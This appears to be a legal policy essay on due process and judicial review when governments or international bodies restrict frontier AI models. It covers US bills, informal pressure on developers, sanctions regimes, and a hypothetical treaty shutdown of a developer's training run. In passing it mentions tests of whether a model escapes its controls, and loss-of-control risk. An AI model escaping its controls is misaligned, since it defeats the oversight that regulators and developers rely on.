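No binding precedent settles this. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a rule that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. He won in a trial court and before an appeals panel. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

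If courts do apply the First Amendment, how strictly they review a testing requirement will depend largely on how they see the tests. A test of whether a model escapes from its controls has little to do with ideas, so the government would need only an important reason for it. A test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen examines the content of the model's output, so a court might demand a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this stricter standard. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

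In September 2025, they worried that some judges would find the danger of losing control of a model too abstract. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 have since given the government real examples.

### Three federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, appeared on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without its original Republican lead sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act followed. Hashim and colleagues compare them.

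| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need approval before release? | No | Yes | Its models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Who tests the models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

Developers would bear the burden of delay under the MONITOR Act, because a model would stay off the market until someone approved it. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says developers would get due process under the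 bill, but doesn't specify a hearing, a deadline or a court.

Where a statute doesn't provide its own procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act fills some of the gaps. A developer could challenge a refusal as arbitrary, or ask a judge to order a decision that the agency had "unreasonably delayed". But a judge who finds unreasonable delay normally orders the agency only to make a decision, so the developer could win its lawsuit and still not get a licence.

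The July version of the FRONTIER Act has by far the most detailed procedure, though the revision may have changed some of it. The July version requires large developers to register but not to get approval. For ordinary breaches, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general must sue, and the penalty can reach $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary's strongest power is an emergency order suspending a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

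The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes by the model, or a loss of control. "Imminent" means only that such a risk is present or impending, so the Secretary doesn't have to think a disaster is likely.

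Suppose the Secretary serves Corvane with a provisional order on 1 March 2027. Normally Corvane would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time. Corvane must apply for a hearing by 11 March. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and rule. The order expires on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

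At the hearing, Corvane can see everything the Secretary relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence, so Corvane would get more access to the evidence than the court gave Ralls. The Secretary has the burden of proof, but needs only "adequate evidence" and can choose the hearing officer. The Secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, who would run the new regulatory programme, but can ignore the advice.

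The biggest weakness is the delay before a court can review the order. Corvane can sue only after a final order, and only in the federal trial court in Washington, which reviews the order under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, no judge can review it. At $3 million a day, Corvane would lose $135 million in 45 days without any court considering whether its model was dangerous. It could still argue that the law is unconstitutional, but that is a different claim from saying the Secretary got the facts wrong.

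Some limit on early lawsuits makes sense, because a developer could otherwise ask a judge within hours to suspend an order, before the government had organised its evidence. Letting Corvane go to court once the Secretary had ruled on its hearing would fix the problem with little extra delay. The ban on repeating a provisional order on essentially the same facts already stops the Secretary from extending the 45 days indefinitely.

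The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action that breaks this rule. Because the rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, it might apply to an official's phone call as well as a formal order. But officials could avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as foreign access to the technology, and the developer would then have to prove that reason was a pretext.

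Provisions like this can protect the public poorly if the permitted procedure is too narrow. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. A company that has already been subject to one abrupt order has good reason to want limits on future orders, but it also has a commercial interest in making those limits tight.

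### Permission without a licensing law

The government has already come close to licensing models without any of these bills. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Because the reviews are voluntary, agencies issue no formal refusal that a developer could challenge in court.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration later withdrew part of it. Mark and Scher had argued nine months earlier that no existing agency had the authority to license models in general, and that Congress would have to create that authority. The June order covered two models from one company, so it doesn't refute their argument, but it shows how far an agency can go with a power that Congress gave it for another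 purpose.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order because most court review was unavailable to it. The export rules allow a firm to appeal many decisions within the Commerce Department, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the bureau that made the decision.

OpenAI was planning an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model that summer. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic, and it puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks, apparently because it doubts that OpenAI acted freely.

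OpenAI could legally have refused. It might also have had its own reasons to start with a small release, as developers sometimes do with powerful models. But the government gave it no written reasons to answer and had no deadline for deciding. If officials had taken three months, OpenAI could only have waited or ignored them.

### When courts treat pressure as coercion

American courts sometimes treat an informal request as an official act. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them. Four publishers sued, and in Bantam Books v. Sullivan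 (1963) the Supreme Court held that the commission's system was censorship without any of the necessary safeguards. The Court allowed the publishers to sue even though the distributor had given in.

In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Court applied the same idea to a regulator with enforcement powers. Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurers over policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, had promoted. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this was an unconstitutional threat if the allegations were true.

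Although the insurers had broken the law, Vullo couldn't use her powers over them to silence the NRA. She could still prosecute the insurers and criticise the NRA as much as she liked. Courts consider the official's tone, power over the listener and mention of consequences, and whether the listener understood the message as a threat, but no single factor decides the case.

The evidence on whether officials threatened OpenAI over its launch is mixed. They clearly had power over the company, having just used it on a competitor, and OpenAI could reasonably have felt threatened. But nobody outside the conversation knows what the officials said, and a polite request from a powerful agency isn't automatically a threat, since otherwise governments could hardly ask companies for anything.

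Other people would find it harder to sue. Four weeks after Vullo, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Court dismissed a claim that federal officials had pressured social-media platforms into removing posts. The users who sued couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the removals. A business that lost access to GPT-5.6 would have the same difficulty, because OpenAI might have limited the launch anyway.

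Bantam Books and Vullo are also both free speech cases. If releasing a model isn't speech, a developer would need another claim. A claim under the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a final decision with legal consequences, and a request has none. Whether weights are speech is unsettled, and the answer affects challenges to informal pressure as well as to licensing.

### The request to pause cryptography research

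The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 it urged immediate action to upgrade encryption standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA.

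The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They may have declined the request or accepted part of it.

The NSA had a good reason to be discreet, because a public order to stop work on a particular kind of encryption would tell hostile intelligence services where to look. But the NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that only it knows about helps it spy. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

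A free-speech claim would be strongest against a formal ban on publishing mathematical results. Such results, unlike model weights, are meant for other people to read, so the ban would be close to a classic prior restraint. The government has rarely won such cases. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

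A government request avoids that test as long as nobody backs it with a threat. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that publishing new work on cryptography might break export laws. Researchers presented their papers anyway, and in the early 1980s the agency and academics agreed that authors could voluntarily submit papers for review. The system worked partly because researchers could ignore the agency without losing much. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to fear from the government, which can restrict their exports, investigate them and stop buying from them.

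### Whether informal pressure is worth keeping

Defenders of informal pressure can point out that it did less damage than a formal order in 2026. OpenAI kept serving some customers and launched broadly within weeks, while the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Talks with the developer can also produce a narrower restriction than officials would write on their own, because the developer knows which users or features create the danger. And if the government is wrong, it can change its mind without defending a published decision in court.

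These advantages depend on officials using their influence only for safety. The Center for American Progress objects that a government can punish one developer and then control the next without a licensing law. The Cato Institute objects to approval power itself. A licensing law with clear standards, deadlines and appeals would answer much of the Center's complaint about informal control, but it would add to the Cato Institute's concern.

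The Cato Institute's warning about capture applies at least as well to informal pressure. An official who wants to favour one developer can approve its launch in a day and leave a rival waiting, with no published standard for comparing the two cases. A written licensing decision would at least give the rival some evidence. But an agency that can withhold a licence has power over every developer, including those that would have ignored informal pressure.

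A good rule would let officials ask informally for a delay, since some emergencies leave no time for anything else, but make them confirm the request in writing within a few days. The confirmation would give the reason, an end date and whether the developer is free to refuse. A developer that later claimed coercion could show it to a judge. Secret requests could go to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. The July FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each emergency order within three days, so extending the duty to requests would take little extra work.

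## Review of decisions by international bodies

A firm can usually challenge a national government's punishment in a court with power over that government. If an international body makes the decision, there may be no such court. Treaties give most international organisations immunity from lawsuits so that the judges of one member state cannot control a body that belongs to all its members. No international body can yet order a developer to stop training a model, but several proposals would create one.

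International bodies' immunity from lawsuits in national courts has limits. In Waite and Kennedy v. Germany (1999), the European Court of Human Rights let German courts turn away two contract workers who wanted to sue the European Space Agency, partly because the workers could take their complaint to the agency's own appeals board. But in 2013 the court accepted the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no alternative. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), Indian villagers sued the World Bank's private-lending arm over a coal plant it had financed. The US Supreme Court held that such bodies have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which doesn't cover commercial activity in the United States. The villagers still lost because most of what they complained about had happened in India.

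International courts are seldom an alternative, because firms usually lack standing, the right to bring a case. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decides only disputes between states. A developer would have to persuade its government to sue, and that government might prefer to drop the complaint in exchange for concessions on another issue.

| System | Who investigates | Who decides first | Who reviews | Who can ask for a review |
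|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN terrorist list | Governments | A committee of the Security Council's 15 members | An Ombudsperson, who makes a recommendation to the committee | The listed person or organisation |
| World Bank bans on contractors | The Bank's investigators | A Bank officer | The Bank's Sanctions Board | The accused firm |
| International sport | The sport's federation | The federation | The Court of Arbitration for Sport, then a Swiss court | The athlete or club |
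| World trade disputes | The governments in dispute | A panel of three experts, as a rule | Nobody, unless both governments accept arbitration | Either government |
| Nuclear inspection | International inspectors | A board of 35 governments | Nobody | Nobody |

### Terrorist listings and the Kadi judgments

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida or the Taliban. To comply, the EU froze his assets without showing him any evidence. He could not sue the UN, so he challenged the EU regulation freezing his assets. In 2005 the lower EU court largely refused to review the regulation, because doing so would have meant indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decisions.

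In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice overturned a lower court's ruling and held that, although it had no power over the UN, it could check any EU measure against fundamental rights, even one that copied a UN list. It annulled the EU's freeze on Kadi's assets because he had had no chance to answer the case against him. The judges allowed three months to correct this, during which the European Commission sent him a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen.

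The EU courts also annulled that decision. In its final judgment, in 2013, the Court of Justice required at least one of the stated reasons to be detailed enough and backed by evidence. Judges may examine secret evidence that the accused can't see. If officials withhold it from the judges too, the judges must decide without it. Nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations against Kadi.

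The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009, 15 months after the first judgment. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the listed person and recommends whether to remove that person's name. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members vote to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi came off the UN list through this process in October 2012, 11 years after the committee added him.

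The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had accepted 111 petitions by late September 2024. The procedure still works. On 9 June 2025, the sanctions committee removed a name from its list after considering the Ombudsperson's report, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*. But the Ombudsperson can't overrule the committee, and the UN left the post vacant for almost a year from August 2017.

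The UN probably wouldn't have offered as much review of its sanctions listings without outside pressure. EU judges could not change the UN list, but they could make it unenforceable across the EU, which gave the Security Council a reason to improve its procedure.

### The World Bank's sanctions on contractors

The World Bank bars firms that commit fraud, corruption or similar misconduct from the projects it finances. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) describes a two-tier system. After the Integrity Vice Presidency investigates, the Office of Suspension and Debarment reviews the evidence and proposes a penalty. A firm that disagrees can appeal to the Sanctions Board, whose members come from outside the Bank's staff.

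Most World Bank sanctions don't involve a decision by the Sanctions Board. The World Bank Group's *Sanctions System Data Companion* reports 850 sanctions in public-sector projects from July 2006 to June 2025. The firm or person didn't contest the proposed penalty in 425 cases and settled in another 263. The Sanctions Board decided the other 162. Firms can also send the suspension office a short explanation before any appeal. The office received 195 of these explanations, reduced the penalty in 40 cases and dropped four cases.

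An appeal takes about ten months on average. The Bank can suspend a firm while its case is open, so an innocent firm may lose most of a year's contracts. In the year to June 2025 the Board cleared two firms and one individual. Its decisions are final, although it can reconsider them in rare cases, for example if decisive new evidence appears.

Under a 2010 agreement, five development banks enforce one another's bans, so a firm wrongly banned by one also loses business with the other four. In the year to June 2025, the World Bank adopted 20 of the other banks' bans, including 11-year bans on a group of Ecuadorian companies that the Inter-American Development Bank had sanctioned.

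A Canadian case shows how immunity can keep evidence from defendants. After receiving tips from World Bank investigators, police charged employees of SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company, with planning to bribe officials over a bridge in Bangladesh. The defendants sought the investigators' records, but in 2016 Canada's Supreme Court held that the Bank didn't have to produce them. A trial judge later threw out the police wiretaps because they rested on gossip and rumour, and the prosecution collapsed in 2017. An SNC-Lavalin subsidiary had already accepted a ten-year ban in a settlement with the Bank over this project and another, so the Bank's Sanctions Board never tested the evidence.

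The accused may not see all the evidence, even on appeal. In December 2025 the World Bank updated its procedures for projects involving its investment-insurance arm, adding rules on requests to withhold evidence from the accused, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026).

### Sports arbitration

Sports federations are private bodies without the immunity of international organisations, but athletes who want to compete have to accept their rules. Those rules usually send disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. Normally only Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court reviews its awards, and only on narrow grounds, such as a conflict with Swiss public policy.

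Caster Semenya, an Olympic champion runner from South Africa, challenged a World Athletics rule that required some women with high natural testosterone to lower it before competing. The arbitrators upheld the rule in 2019, and the Swiss court rejected Semenya's appeal in 2020. Semenya then sued Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights, because World Athletics isn't bound by the human rights convention (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025).

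In July 2025 the court's Grand Chamber found that Semenya hadn't had a fair hearing. Because the arbitration was compulsory and Semenya's personal rights were at stake, the Swiss judges should have reviewed the award much more rigorously, according to PILA's *Grand Chamber Finds Switzerland Failed to Ensure Fair Hearing in Semenya Case* (2025). The court wouldn't consider the complaints about privacy and discrimination because they fell outside Switzerland's responsibility, since Semenya is South African and World Athletics is based in Monaco, according to OII Europe's *Semenya v. Switzerland*. The judgment came six years after the arbitrators' award and left the testosterone rule in place.

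FIFA, football's world governing body, fined the Belgian club RFC Seraing and banned it from registering players because it had sold investors a share in players' transfer rights. The Court of Arbitration for Sport and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court largely upheld the penalty, and Belgian courts treated the arbitration award as final. In *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v FIFA* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court in the EU must be able to check whether such an award is compatible with the EU's basic legal principles.

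National judges may review arbitral awards even if neither side asks, according to Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals*. They must also be able to suspend an award at once, as the law firm Dupont-Hissel's *Judgment of the CJEU in the case of RFC Seraing v FIFA* points out. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* objects that the CJEU's ruling invites courts to interfere outside the usual procedures for setting aside or enforcing awards, and could disrupt the whole system of review.

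That risk would be more serious for AI than for football. If a Belgian court lifts FIFA's ban, a Belgian club can register a few players, but if one country's court lifted a worldwide limit on training, developers could move their largest runs there.

### Trade disputes without an appeal court

Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO). If Indonesia stops exporting nickel ore, European steelmakers have to persuade the EU to bring a case for them. A panel decides whether the measure broke the trade rules, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose ruling settled the case.

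The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, complaining that it had exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case, and it now has none. Governments can still appeal, though, and a panel's report can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the case by appealing.

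The EU won its nickel case against Indonesia in November 2022, and Indonesia appealed the next month. The United States did the same in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had defended on national security grounds. The EU, China, Japan and other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

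An international AI body could fail like this without anyone abolishing it. If one government stopped the appointment of reviewers, the loser of any later case could avoid the result.

### Inspectors who report to governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors gather the facts, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can report it to the UN Security Council. In June 2025, the day before Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions.

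The IAEA's standard inspection agreement allows arbitration of most disputes, but not of a finding by the agency's board that the agency can't verify that nuclear material hasn't been diverted. Iran, for example, couldn't appeal such a finding. States accepted this exception partly because they didn't want a slow court case about a possible bomb. The disadvantage is that governments with their own interests judge whether the inspectors' evidence is good enough, and a state with enough allies on the board can avoid a finding it deserves.

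Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member had used this power by 2025, even though chemical weapons killed people in Syria after it joined in 2013. Demanding an inspection is politically risky, partly because the government that asked for it would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

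Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have had better access to a judge than its member states. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's head, José Bustani, and the member states voted to dismiss him. He complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In 2003 it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. The tribunal had jurisdiction because the OPCW had agreed in advance to accept its rulings on staff disputes. A treaty could give AI developers a similar right to challenge decisions before an independent tribunal.

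### What the proposals for AI bodies provide

The most detailed enforcement plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. That limit is below the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

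A technical body would administer the system and could pause a training run if it saw worrying capabilities. A state that discovered a run over the limit in its territory would have to halt it, and the run could resume only with the body's approval. Any development that broke the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A firm that broke a limit by miscounting its operations would therefore face that presumption.

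The draft's article on disputes gives rights only to states. A state that raised a concern about another would get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. The state could then ask the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, to adjudicate. The Council has no deadline for its decision. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offending state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes.

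The Council acts only when its members agree, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council agrees to stop it. But in their proposal, the Council must agree before an inspection can start. They note that the convention encourages members to refer cases to the International Court of Justice, but their own dispute article mentions no court.

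The drafters chose this design because they think states will act alone unless decisions come within hours or days. They also doubt that either power would join a system it couldn't check for itself, and a treaty without a veto would be useless if no state joined it. But the draft already limits one emergency measure. If the head of the technical body tightens a threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, while a pause on a developer's training run has no such limit.

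*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a shorter draft that also borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The other detailed plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not developers. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips.

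This resembles aviation, where a UN agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues reject the IAEA's practice of referring violations to the Security Council, calling this process highly politicised and too slow for AI.

Under this plan, a developer keeps its ordinary rights because its own government would impose any fine and its own courts would review it, which is an advantage over the superintelligence draft. But the plan's sections on certification and governance describe no appeal for a country that loses its certificate. Suppose a country has ten AI developers and its regulator ignores one that breaks the rules. If the organisation withdraws the country's certificate, the other nine also lose their foreign markets, and they can't defend themselves because they haven't been accused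 of anything.

The country could complain to the WTO about the import bans. Trager and colleagues think such bans would probably be lawful if they effectively reduced the risks, since governments may restrict trade to protect safety when they have no reasonable, less restrictive alternative. A panel could decide whether a particular ban met these conditions. But the WTO has no working Appellate Body, so an importing country that lost could appeal and keep its ban.

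The organisation would offer to monitor developers directly for small countries that lack the expertise, and those countries' governments would decide the penalties. A developer could challenge a penalty in a national court, but the organisation that supplied the evidence might be immune from producing its records, as the World Bank was in Canada.

### A shutdown order against Corvane

Suppose Ireland has joined a treaty like the superintelligence draft, and the imaginary developer Corvane is training a model there with approval. The run has used 8 × 10²³ operations so far. Inspectors discover that Corvane abandoned an earlier, faulty run of 3 × 10²³ operations and reused some of its data. They count the two as one run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit. Corvane says the runs are separate because the new model kept none of the old model's parameters. The technical body finds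 a violation, and Ireland must order Corvane to stop.

The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, which seems to favour Corvane but doesn't settle the question.

| Route | Who can use it | How fast | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the treaty's Executive Council to overturn the finding | Ireland | No deadline | The United States or China must be willing to veto it |
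| Sue the technical body | Probably nobody | Not applicable | Immunity |
| International Court of Justice | Ireland, against another state | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a judgment | The other state must have accepted the court's power |
| Sue Ireland in the Irish courts | Corvane | Days or weeks for a temporary order, months or years for a judgment | The ruling wouldn't bind the treaty body |
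| European Court of Human Rights | Corvane, after losing in Ireland | Years | It can't cancel the finding |

Corvane's only quick route is to sue the Irish government. Ireland would argue that the treaty left it no choice, but that argument failed in Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland (2016). The European Court of Human Rights held that Swiss courts should have checked that a UN listing wasn't arbitrary before letting the government confiscate the listed person's assets. An Irish judge who followed that approach could check Corvane's logs to see whether the inspectors had any basis for adding the two runs together.

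If the judge ruled for Corvane, Ireland would have to choose between obeying its court and complying with the treaty. Other members might call for sanctions on Ireland, and the draft would allow harsher measures. The government therefore has a strong reason to defend an order it thinks is wrong.

An American developer with the same two runs as Corvane would be in a better position, because the United States could veto the technical body's decision and Ireland cannot. A veto could protect a firm from a mistaken finding, but it could equally protect one that had knowingly broken the limit.

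### Would review let violators delay?

One objection to allowing appeals is that they give a violator more time. Suppose a developer, Corvane, needs 20 more days to finish training a model and an appeal takes 30. If the appeal suspended the order to stop training, Corvane would have a finished model before anyone ruled. It could copy the weights to another country, and a judgment against it would then change little.

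The order should stay in force during the appeal. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Corvane could resume from the last copy if it won. If idle chips cost it €1 million a day, a 30-day appeal would cost €30 million, a large but recoverable loss. Corvane would also want a quick ruling, since delay would no longer help it. A year's wait would cost €365 million and might leave it with an outdated model, so the reviewers would need a deadline. The time limit could pause whenever the developer withheld records or refused access.

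Review is harder when the evidence is secret. Corvane already holds the logs its case depends on, but a government might learn of a hidden run from an informant or an intercepted message, and showing the developer the evidence could expose the source. The Kadi judgments suggest a compromise, in which the developer gets a summary and the reviewers see the evidence itself. Some governments, though, would rather lose a case than trust the reviewers with their secrets.

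The United States and China might also refuse to let any outside panel overrule them. They would give up less authority to a panel with a narrower role. Three independent experts could decide within 14 days only whether a run had crossed the limit, and the Council would choose the response. Corvane could go to the panel without waiting for Ireland.

Governments should be able to use the panel too. Under the present draft, Ireland couldn't get a suspected hidden training run in China inspected without China's consent. With access to the panel, it could submit satellite images and electricity records, and the panel could publish a finding even if the Council did nothing. The Council's members could still ignore the finding, but they would have to do so publicly.
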